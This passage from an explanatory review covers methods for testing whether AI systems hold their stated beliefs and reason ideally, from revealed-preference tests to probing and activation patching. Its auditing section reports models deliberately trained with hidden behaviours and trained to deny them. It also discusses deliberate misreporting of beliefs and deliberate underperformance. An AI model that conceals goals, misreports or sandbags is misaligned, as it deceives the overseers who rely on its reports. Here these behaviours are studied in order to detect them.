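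In nine of the 16 pairs, the confidence interval for this statistic was above zero, so the choices were strictly consistent with the stated beliefs. In six, including all four diabetes pairs, the interval included zero but no negative values, so the choices were weakly consistent. The only violation was Llama on fever, with an interval from −0.018 to −0.005. Weak consistency is a low standard, because even choices that ignore the stated probability meet it.

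A model could do well on one condition and badly on the other. On the crying children task, Llama's monotonicity statistic was the highest of all 16, but its decisions contained the most information missing from its stated probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues also asked for the probabilities again with a prompt that said the answers would be scored for accuracy. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers simply repeated the original prompt. Llama's answers changed considerably more.

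### Why a pass would not be proof

Yamin and colleagues' Proposition 5 shows that sufficiency and monotonicity hold if and only if there is some near-rational agent that truly believes the stated probabilities and produces the same pattern of stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes. (The proposition allows a slightly wider range of penalties than their main definition.) Unless the tester assumes more about the agent's utility, checking these two conditions therefore gives all the evidence these data can provide about whether the stated beliefs are real. If a newer model satisfied both conditions, its behavior would match that of some such agent, but this wouldn't prove that the model is one.

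A model that always states exactly half the probability it believes illustrates the gap. Suppose it diagnoses a condition whenever it believes the probability is above 40%, and so whenever its stated probability is above 20%. The tester can recover the belief by doubling the stated probability, so the decision adds no information and sufficiency holds. Monotonicity also holds, because diagnoses become more common as the stated probability rises.

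The tester would conclude that the data fit an agent that believes the stated probabilities and makes the diagnosis when the probability is above 20%. Such an agent considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, while the actual model considers it only 1.5 times as bad. The tester has mistaken false reports for a difference in values, and no number of further cases of the same kind would correct this. Comparing the reports with the true outcomes would show that the stated probabilities were too low, but not that they were insincere, because a model might actually believe probabilities that are too low.

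Yamin and colleagues therefore describe passing their tests as closer to a failure to refute the stated beliefs than to proof that the model holds them. They add that the tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated system. Andrews reports that the group has since estimated models' utility functions from their diagnostic choices. If a model halved the probabilities it reported, any estimate that took those reports at face value would be wrong in the same way.

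## How the tests themselves are checked

A valid test of ideal reasoning passes systems that follow the ideal procedure, fails systems that do not, and predicts what a system will choose on new problems. No black-box test can detect a different procedure that always makes the same choices as the ideal one, but a tester can list plausible alternative procedures and measure how often the test detects each one.

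### Power against random choice

The power of a test is the probability that it fails a system that lacks the property being tested. In the earlier budget test, a system has 10 to spend on two goods, first at prices of 1 and 2 and then at prices of 2 and 1. A system that picks a point uniformly at random along each budget line buys between 0 and 10 units of the cheaper good each time. It violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference only if it buys fewer than 10/3 units both times, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Every system that maximises an increasing utility function passes, but so do eight in nine random choosers. A pass therefore raises the odds of utility maximisation against random choice by a factor of only 9/8.

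Bronars introduced this comparison with uniform random choice in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987). It has since become the usual one, according to Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (2013).

More budgets make the test harder to pass by luck. If the system faces each of the two budgets k times and chooses independently each time, it violates the axiom with probability (1 − (2/3)^k)². This is 0.11 for k = 1, 0.50 for k = 3 and 0.97 for k = 10. Repeating a budget adds nothing if the system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so testers usually vary the prices and the income. The budget lines also have to cross, because no pair of choices can violate the axiom if only the income rises.

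Andreoni and colleagues calculated the power of two experiments, one in which people divided money between themselves and a partner, and one in which they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Random choosers would violate the axiom 75% of the time in the first and 91% in the second, while 9% and 44% of the actual participants did. The random choosers' average efficiency index was 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second. An index of 0.85 would be below the random average in the first and above it in the second, so a score means little without a random baseline for the same budgets.

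People rarely choose uniformly at random, and budget lines may cross far from the bundles people consider. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also create artificial choosers by combining one person's choice from the first budget with another person's choice from the second. In two small examples with the same pair of budgets, 25% of these artificial choosers violate the axiom in one and none do in the other. Simulating uniformly random choices gives a violation rate of about 12% in both.

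A test can also be so strict that almost everyone fails. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 budgets in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied the axiom. A simple pass-or-fail score would group nearly consistent people with random choosers. Language models' near-perfect scores come from easier conditions. Andrews points out that the tests of GPT-3.5 used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, any inconsistency shows up in some pair of choices. With three or more, a system can be consistent in every pair and still violate the axiom through a longer cycle, so there are more ways to fail.

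### Systems whose workings are known

Random choice is only one alternative to ideal reasoning, and usually not the most plausible. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out correct answers to sums far more often than chance would allow. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was watching people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping. Pfungst's method was to think of another way to get the right answers and then arrange a case in which it would fail.

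A tester can apply this method to reference systems, whose workings are known. Umbrella program A calculates its answers, and program B looks them up. A third useful system, an imitator, stores thousands of solved problems and answers a new one by copying the solution to the most similar one. If a test gives the imitator the same score as A, a high score on that test is not evidence of calculation.

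*GARP-EFM* generates artificial consumers that serve as a reference system for the budget test. For each new budget, it draws bundles until one is consistent with all the consumer's earlier choices. These consumers pass because the generator checks the axiom at each step. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits their choices, but the generator doesn't use one.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment that could reveal whether a model is imitating people. The experimenters told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about a country with two currencies of equal value, one of which people tend to prefer. The models then chose between a safe payment and a lottery. A model that takes the safe payment more often just because it comes in the popular currency is copying a human preference, since the two currencies are worth the same.

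### Models with a planted goal

Researchers can also train a language model to have a particular hidden behaviour and check whether an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess, and for half of them this training also penalised confessions directly.

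The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and each combination of model and tool set had 16 runs.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| chat plus the best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| average over tools, easiest type of model | 51.3% |
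| average over tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second language model to write varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. Models were easiest to audit when they had been trained on documents and not directly penalized for confessing, and hardest when they had been trained on conversations and directly penalized for confessing.

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With chat alone, the auditor discovered in 60 of 64 runs that a model strongly favoured animal welfare. It rarely discovered that another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor had a tool that made this second model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 29 of 32 runs, because the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor could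 recognise the behaviour but had not come up with the right input.

These rates limit what a clean audit can show. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour and an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds a planted behaviour 35.5% of the time, a model that passes one audit still has a 39% chance of having a hidden behaviour. With a detection rate of 58%, the chance is 30%. Identifying a procedure should be harder than finding a hidden goal, because a goal that makes any practical difference will affect some choices, but different procedures can produce the same choices.

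Sheshadri and colleagues mention two earlier exercises with human auditors. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, but in the other, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. They also note that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. If so, the rates above are too optimistic.

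AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. False alarms are a real risk because, according to the instructions for auditors in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model without a planted behaviour will still invent a goal if its prompt leads it to claim one. These invented goals are usually generic and change from one answer to the next, so asking several times helps to identify them, but auditors also need ordinary models for comparison.

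The reference models need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two conditions in advance for 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that this rate was more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more than the original did, but they used a lower standard and a different base model. If a model hardly ever shows a behaviour, an auditor may miss it even with a good method.

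### Changes that should make no difference

An ideal reasoner's choice depends on the evidence and the options, so it should stay the same if the tester changes only their order or wording. For example, suppose umbrella program A is given two signs, a dark cloud and a falling barometer, which are independent given the weather. It multiplies its prior odds of rain, 1/4, by 8/3 and 1.4. In either order, the result is odds of 0.93, or a probability of 0.48.

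Checking invariance can catch rivals that a larger sample would miss. Suppose a system always spends 80% of its money on whichever good the prompt names first. If the order never changes, it buys exactly what a maximiser of x^0.8 × y^0.2 would buy, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods, so it passes the budget test with any number of budgets. But if the tester always names the more expensive good first, a system with 10 to spend buys (2,4) when the prices are 1 and 2, and (4,2) when they are 2 and 1. These choices violated the axiom in the earlier example, so two budgets are enough to catch the system.

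The order in which options are listed affects many language models' choices to some degree. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between a short-term and a long-term option at ten time horizons. Relabelling the options from a and b to x and y usually made little difference. But swapping their order led models from several families to give the same answer less than half the time at horizons of one to five years. A model choosing at random would give the same answer about half the time, so a rate well below that indicates a preference for a position in the list.

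The effect of category order varies greatly between systems. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) asked two systems, Laya and Jev, to sort short texts into categories, then repeated the task with the categories listed in a different order. Depending on the dataset, Laya changed its answer in 62% to 77% of comparisons and Jev in 6% to 20%. The study did not test how often Laya changes its answer when the order stays the same, so some of its reversals may be random variation rather than an effect of order.

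Testers often deal with order effects by randomising the order. *Style over Story* (2025), which measured models' preferences among 200 constraints on a story, shuffled the constraints for each run and compared five versions of the prompt. Shuffling, like Buchanan and Foster's averaging over two orders, corrects the average but leaves order effects in the individual choices.

### Replies to the evidence of instability

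One reply to critics is that harmless rewording changes less than they suggest. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries on six traits in five deployment contexts, with 20 repetitions for each wording. Rewording the question significantly changed a country's rank in 8.9% of cases, mostly on subjective traits. Changing the context changed it in 35.6%. Only the rewording figure clearly counts against the model, because a context can give an ideal reasoner information that justifies a different answer. The 8.9% is also a minimum, since 20 repetitions will miss many small shifts.

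A second reply is that the inconsistency is real but has a different explanation. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They tested whether each model's choices could come from a single ranking with random noise. If they did, and A beat B 80% of the time and B beat C 70% of the time, A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time.

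Every model violated this condition significantly on every set of items, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and uses one at random for each answer. Suppose a model uses the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B equally often. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Voting can produce the same cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Mixtures of rankings often predicted choices outside the fitted data better than a single ranking did. In the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared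 with 2.6 for human data.

Chawla and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data with a known number of rankings. It worked well for up to four rankings and less well for five, so the highest estimates are the least certain. The method found about 4.9 rankings in OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations, where differences in values cannot explain the result. It found only one ranking for Gemma 4 in the moral dilemmas, but the earlier test had ruled out any single ranking with independent noise, so the mixture does not explain the violations that test found.

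Even if this account is right, a system that switches between rankings is not a single expected-utility maximiser. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that classical revealed-preference theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. It also finds that results for language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

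### Changes that should make a difference

Transfer tests change something relevant and check whether the system adjusts correctly without further practice, unlike invariance tests, which change something irrelevant. Maloney and Mamassian (2009) proposed transfer tests in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* because near-ideal performance, though necessary, is only weak evidence that people use Bayesian decision theory. They showed that a process that hardly resembles Bayesian decision theory can combine visual cues almost optimally.

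In the umbrella example, suppose the owner moves to a drier town, where it rains on only 5% of days, and gives each program the new prior. After dark cloud, the probability of rain is now

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.04 / 0.325 = 0.12.

This is below the threshold of 0.25, so A leaves the umbrella at home. B's table of old answers has no place for a prior, so B still recommends carrying it. C replaces its wrong prior with the new one and also leaves the umbrella, so this change doesn't expose C's wrong penalty for getting wet. A prior of 0.15 does expose it, but B then happens to be right:

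| New prior | Chance of rain after dark cloud | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | leave | carry | leave |
| 0.15 | 0.32 | carry | carry | leave |

A larger table would pass both tests. It would need only 198 rows, one for each combination of sky and whole-percent prior from 1% to 99%. If the tester also varies the reliability of the clouds and the penalty for getting wet, with 100 values for each, the table needs about two million rows, while A's code stays the same length. But a large enough table can contain all the right answers for any finite list of changes.

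Transfer is still stronger evidence than repetition. Testing on more mornings with the old prior cannot distinguish A from the two-row table, but a new problem can, because a table contains the answer only if someone anticipated the problem. If a system without the answer guesses correctly half the time, ten correct answers to new problems favour the calculator over that system by about 1,000 to 1. The evidence is weaker against an imitator, which often does better than guessing. A tester can strengthen it by waiting until the system is complete, then choosing problems whose answers differ from that of the most similar familiar problem, such as a dark cloud with a prior of 5%.

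### Transfer tests on people and language models

In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) tested transfer in people. Participants guessed the horizontal position of a hidden octopus from eight scattered dots. The octopus's colour showed which of two regions it was in, and its position varied more in one region than in the other. Participants could learn both priors over three blocks of 300 trials with feedback. The experimenters then introduced a much wider scatter of dots, which made the dots less reliable.

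A Bayesian would immediately rely less on dots with the new scatter than on dots with the medium scatter. With the narrower prior, the ideal weight on the centre of the dots falls from 0.47 to 0.18. Someone who had learned a separate response for each combination of prior and scatter would need more practice first. In the first experiment, participants did not give the new dots significantly less weight than the medium ones. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the two priors differed in spread, and this time participants gave the new dots less weight, though still far more than the ideal.

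The first result alone might suggest that people were using something like a lookup table. The second suggests that they failed at least partly because they hadn't learned the priors well enough. A system that calculates its answers can also fail a transfer test if it lacks information, so the tester has to confirm that it knows the facts it needs. In the second result, participants adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so they only partly passed. In a simpler task that Kiryakova and colleagues describe, Sato and Kording (2014) found that people who had learned a new prior with one level of sensory noise immediately applied it to another, without feedback.

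*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a similar test of GPT-3 and later GPT models. Its author and Martha Lewis took puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and specified an alphabet with some letters reordered or with symbols instead of letters. People solved the new versions about as well as the originals, but the models did substantially worse. These models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it shows how a model can match people on the original problems without matching them on close variants.

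### What the score measures

Even a powerful test with good controls may measure something other than the ability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing a test is meant to measure. For example, Chen and colleagues described consistency in the budget experiments as economic rationality, but a high score does not show whether a system updates its beliefs correctly, because the task involves no new evidence.

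For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. The review covers articles up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

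The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Similarly, a good score on a decision-making test that uses only round probabilities and small prizes does not predict how a system will choose when the probabilities are less round or the prizes are larger.

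A system can also get the right answer from the wrong rule. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a study in which AI models solved visual puzzles and stated the rule behind each answer. When their answers were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules fitted all the examples but missed the concept the puzzle was meant to test.

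### Contamination

A model may have seen the test questions, or near copies of them, during training, so it can recall the answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls this test data contamination and distinguishes it from task contamination, in which the model has seen many other examples of the same kind of problem. The paper suggests that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by matching a familiar pattern.

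Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, than on the originals, probably because the originals were in their training data. They recommend keeping some questions private, checking whether source material appears in common training data, and adding a canary string, a unique text that helps developers find the benchmark and remove it from training data. Generating questions by computer also helps, because testers can use new ones each time.

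Consistency tests are fairly well protected against leaked questions because the tester can draw new prices for every run and there is no list of correct answers to leak. Famous puzzles about probability and risk are much more exposed, since books and websites discuss both the mistakes people usually make and the textbook solutions. A system that imitates such texts could reproduce either the mistakes or the solutions, depending on the prompt.

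Even when a test uses new numbers, the system may have practised the same kind of problem in training. How much this task contamination matters depends on the claim being tested. If the system will face the same kinds of problem in use as in training, its score on fresh examples of them is a fair estimate of how often its choices will match an ideal agent's. The score is poor evidence that the system reasons like one, because a system that calculates the answer and one that repeats practised patterns should both do well. To tell them apart, the tester needs problems on which the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer.

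## Experiments that compare choices with internal computation

While a neural network works on a problem, it holds its intermediate results as lists of numbers called activations. Besides setting harder problems, a tester with access to the model's internals can read these numbers and change them partway through the computation.

A fourth umbrella program shows why reading a program's memory is not enough. Program D calculates the chance of rain as A does and writes it to a log, but takes its advice from B's two-row table. After dark cloud, A and D both have 0.40 in memory. If the tester overwrites this number with 0.07 in both programs, only A changes its advice.

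### Recommending flights

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) used both techniques on language models that had learned to imitate a Bayesian reasoner. The models and the task came from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025).

In the task, an assistant advises a simulated user over five rounds. Each round offers three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, all converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, hidden from the assistant. A flight's utility is the weighted sum of its four features, and the user always wants the flight with the highest utility. In each round, the assistant recommends a flight and then learns which one the user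 wanted.

There are only 624 possible users, so a computer can work out the ideal recommendation exactly. Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian assistant starts by treating all of them as equally likely. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the users who would have made the observed choice. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, which depends only on the average weights under its current beliefs:

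expected utility = sum over features of (feature value × average weight).

Different beliefs about a user's preferences can have the same averages. Suppose one assistant thinks it equally likely that the user cares only about duration, with a weight of −1, or only about price, also with a weight of −1. Another assistant is certain that the user gives both features a weight of −0.5. Both assistants use an average weight of −0.5 for each feature, so they recommend the same flight from any set of three. Their recommendations can differ only after the user's next choice, which may change the undecided assistant's averages but not the certain one's.

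### Two ways of training the same model

Ordinary language models did badly at this task. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, picked the user's preferred flight 37% of the time after both one round and five, compared with 33% for guessing. The Bayesian assistant improved from 58% to 81%. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not meaningfully improve their results.

Qiu and colleagues then trained copies of three models on example conversations. One copy of each model was trained on advice from the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. Another was trained on advice that always named the flight the user wanted. After five rounds, the first copy of Gemma reached 76% accuracy and the second reached 61%.

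A model learns more from the assistant's educated guesses than from correct answers. In the early rounds, the user's true choice often depends on preferences that the conversation has not revealed, so a model cannot learn to work it out. The assistant's guess, however, always follows from the evidence so far. Qiu and colleagues had expected the guesses to teach the models to stay uncertain and to update gradually.

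The skill also transferred to other tasks. In hotel recommendations, the Bayes-trained Gemma was right 66% of the time, the choice-trained one 53% and the original 37%. In a shopping task with real products, the figures were 73%, 61% and 54%. This is good evidence that the models learned more than a set of answers about flights, but it still comes from their choices, not from their internal computation.

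### Acting like the assistant

Tsvilodub and colleagues set four increasingly demanding requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision maker. It must act like one, represent the right beliefs, act on those beliefs, and turn them into choices using expected utility.

In the fifth round of conversations that neither model had seen in training, the Bayes-trained Gemma made the same recommendation as the assistant 84% of the time, and the choice-trained Gemma 69%. Shuffling the earlier rounds, which tests for invariance to their order, made no significant difference to either model. Replacing three of the user's choices with random ones reduced agreement for both, as Tsvilodub and colleagues had predicted, because the random choices leave the assistant itself unsure.

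When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The choice-trained model's mistakes followed the assistant's ranking less closely, with averages of 48% and 26%. Both models also put far too much probability on their chosen flight, giving it more than 70% on average, while the assistant, which also chooses probabilistically in this comparison, gave its favourite 46%.

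Tsvilodub and colleagues count both models as acting Bayesian because their agreement with the assistant held steady or fell when it should. This is a lenient standard, since the choice-trained model disagreed with the assistant in almost a third of cases.

### Reading beliefs with a probe

A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. A tester chooses these numbers to fit examples with known answers, then tries the formula on new examples. If the formula predicts the new answers well, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form.

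Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to recover the assistant's beliefs from the models' activations. For each feature of a flight, a probe gave a probability to each of the five possible weights. They scored the probes by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. A probe that always gave the five weights equal probability would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

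The best probe score for beliefs after four rounds was 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the choice-trained one. For beliefs after the fifth round, the scores were 0.35 and 0.45. The information appeared between layers 15 and 25 of the network's 42. The same probes found almost nothing in the original Gemma, so the extra training must have added it. Tsvilodub and colleagues count both trained models as representing the right beliefs.

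They also used probes to read the recommendation that each model was forming. A model's actual choice probabilities were closer to the assistant's when this internal recommendation was closer. But the models did not give better advice in conversations where their beliefs looked more accurate. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that the models could still be using their beliefs, since even accurate beliefs lead to uncertain recommendations when the three flights are about equally good. The result therefore leaves open whether the models are like program A or program D.

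### Changing beliefs with a patch

Activation patching is like overwriting the 0.40 in the umbrella program's memory. The tester replaces some of a model's activations with ones recorded in other conversations, lets the model finish, and checks whether its output changes as it should.

Tsvilodub and colleagues made a patch for each of eight beliefs, such as "the user likes long flights" and "the user dislikes high prices". Each patch was the average of the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the assistant held that belief most strongly. They mixed the patch in equal parts with the model's own activations in eight neighbouring layers, for 32 tokens starting where the model learned the user's fourth choice. They then gave the Bayesian assistant the same belief to find out what an ideal reasoner would recommend.

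The assistant changed its recommendation in 31% to 38% of cases, depending on the belief. A model that acts on its beliefs should switch to the same flight as the assistant in those cases and keep its recommendation in the rest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates in these two groups of cases, so a model that never changes its answer scores 0.5.

The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the choice-trained model 0.52. Random patches of the same size had hardly any effect on the Bayes-trained model, so the patch's content mattered, not just the disturbance. Patching stopped working in the later layers, although probes could still read the beliefs there. In those layers the model resembles program D, with a readable belief that no longer affects the answer.

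In most of its failures, the Bayes-trained model did not switch at all. When it did switch, it usually chose the right flight. Patching a single layer at a few tokens had very little effect, so the model seems to store its beliefs across many places. Even the large patch may have missed some of them.

The choice-trained model's score is harder to interpret. It agreed with the assistant in 69% of ordinary cases, far above chance, so it must use the user's earlier choices somehow. It may reach its recommendation without using the beliefs that the probes found, or it may use them at other layers or tokens. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the patch's strength, layers and tokens by testing the Bayes-trained model, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In those tests, full-strength patches produced 96% of the required changes but preserved only 77% of the recommendations that should have stayed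 the same. Half-strength patches produced 82% and preserved 85%. A search tuned to the choice-trained model might have found a setting that worked better for it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked how the Bayes-trained model forms its beliefs. A reasoner can apply Bayes' rule after every round and carry the result forward, or apply it once at the end to all the rounds together, and both methods give the same answer. They blocked connections between parts of the conversation so that the model could use only one method at a time. Agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 68% when the model could use only the all-at-once method, and to 56% when it could use only the round-by-round method. Blocking the same number of connections at random reduced agreement to between 28% and 38%. The model therefore seems closer to the all-at-once method, but neither method describes it well.

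### From beliefs to a recommendation

A model could hold accurate beliefs and act on them but still combine them badly. To check for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues put the beliefs that the probes had decoded from each model into the assistant's expected-utility formula. If the formula gives much better recommendations than the model does, the model is failing to make full use of information it has.

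Using the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, the formula agreed with the assistant in 86% of cases, two percentage points more often than the model itself did. Using the choice-trained model's beliefs, it agreed in 78% of cases, nine points more often than that model did. The paper's title refers to this result, that the Bayes-trained model's advice is about as good as its beliefs allow while the choice-trained model's advice is worse.

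Swapping beliefs between the models supports the same conclusion. Patches from the Bayes-trained model raised the choice-trained model's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61, while patches in the other direction lowered the Bayes-trained model's from 0.77 to 0.61. Even with better beliefs, the choice-trained model did not reach the Bayes-trained model's original 0.77, so the models probably also differ in how they use beliefs.

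None of this shows that the Bayes-trained model calculates expected utilities. Two methods can be right equally often without taking the same steps or even making the same mistakes. The KL divergence between the formula's choice probabilities and the model's was 0.106 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.354 for the choice-trained model. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that they tested this step without intervening on the calculation itself. They conclude that the Bayes-trained model only partly meets the two harder requirements (acting on its beliefs and using expected utility to turn them into choices) and that the choice-trained model fails both.

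### Where the comparison is weak

The choice-trained model agreed with the assistant 15 percentage points less often, so a black-box test would have shown it to be the less Bayesian of the two models without any probes. The internal evidence adds a likely explanation of the difference. The comparison doesn't show that choices can hide a difference in procedure, because that would require two models that make the same choices but work differently inside.

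The results also vary between base models. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated most of the experiments on versions of two other models that Qiu and colleagues had trained in the same way:

| Base model | Effect of patching the Bayes-trained version | Gain from the formula, Bayes-trained | Gain from the formula, choice-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | strongest | 2 points | 9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | present | 3 points | 10 points |
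| Qwen 2.5 7B | near chance | 7 points | 6 points |

Llama follows the same pattern as Gemma. In Qwen, patching hardly worked, and the formula improved on both versions by about the same amount, so the main evidence for the two harder requirements is missing for that model. However, the Bayes-trained Qwen agreed with the assistant more often than the choice-trained one, and its beliefs were more accurate.

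All the models have between seven and nine billion parameters, and all the internal evidence comes from one highly structured task. Linear probes can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so their scores are a lower limit on what the models represent, and some apparent errors in the models' beliefs may be errors in the probes.

### Networks that match the ideal almost exactly

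In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) studied systems whose choices came much closer to the ideal. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on many short tasks drawn at random. In ten kinds of task the network predicted the next observation, and in four it chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

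In one prediction task, a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, a Bayesian assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss, and so needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. In every kind of task, the trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal agents.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal computation by looking for a translation between the network's memory and the Bayesian agent's. A translation succeeds if each translated memory is close to the other agent's real one and leads to the right output. Translation worked well from the network's memory to the Bayesian agent's but not always in the other direction, probably because the networks retained more information than they needed. For example, the Bayesian agent stores the same two counts after heads-tails-heads and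 tails-heads-heads, but a network may store a different memory for each sequence, and no translation could produce both memories from the same counts.

The direction that worked is weaker evidence than it may seem. A lookup table with the right prediction for every sequence of up to 19 tosses would have about a million entries, and a tester could translate each entry into a count of heads and tails. Any system that always predicts correctly must allow a translation like this, because if it treated two sequences with different counts as the same, it would eventually predict wrongly after one of them.

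A simple translation between a network's memory and the Bayesian agent's is better evidence of similar computation than a complicated one. Mikulik and colleagues found that most of the variation in a network's memory lay along as few dimensions as the Bayesian agent's memory has, which would be surprising if the network were just a lookup table. But in the slot-machine tasks, untrained networks often matched the Bayesian agent's memory about as closely as trained ones did. A large random network tends to give each history a distinct memory, and a flexible enough translation can then recover almost anything from it. Probes can mislead in the same way, so testers also try them on untrained models.

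### Accurate orbits without gravity

In astronomy, two very different methods both predict a planet's path well. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, so he could predict a planet's path by fitting a curve. Isaac Newton instead calculated the force on the planet at each moment and worked out how it would move next. Newton's method also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

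In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it briefly on a small set of examples to predict the force on the planet. A model that used Newton's laws should have learned this from those few examples, but this one predicted forces poorly. The formulas that best described its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

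This test examines how a model generalises from a little new data, without looking at its activations. The theory is that a system with the right concepts will extend them in the right way. Vafa and colleagues applied the test to the board game Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained models on a few of the labels, and checked whether they gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same position. The models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, a cruder distinction than the position itself.

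Failure on the force task is consistent with the theorem that a competent agent's policy contains its environment's transition probabilities. Kepler's ellipses also contain the information about where a planet goes next, but they don't specify the force acting on it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring intervals, and it learned this only roughly. This made it hard to calculate distance, which gravity depends on.

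When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, their transformers learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted the model to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. Newton's mechanics can predict the next position from the last two if they are close together in time, while fitting an ellipse requires more of the path. The choice of how many past positions to give the model therefore determined which of the two methods it learned.

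### What people look at

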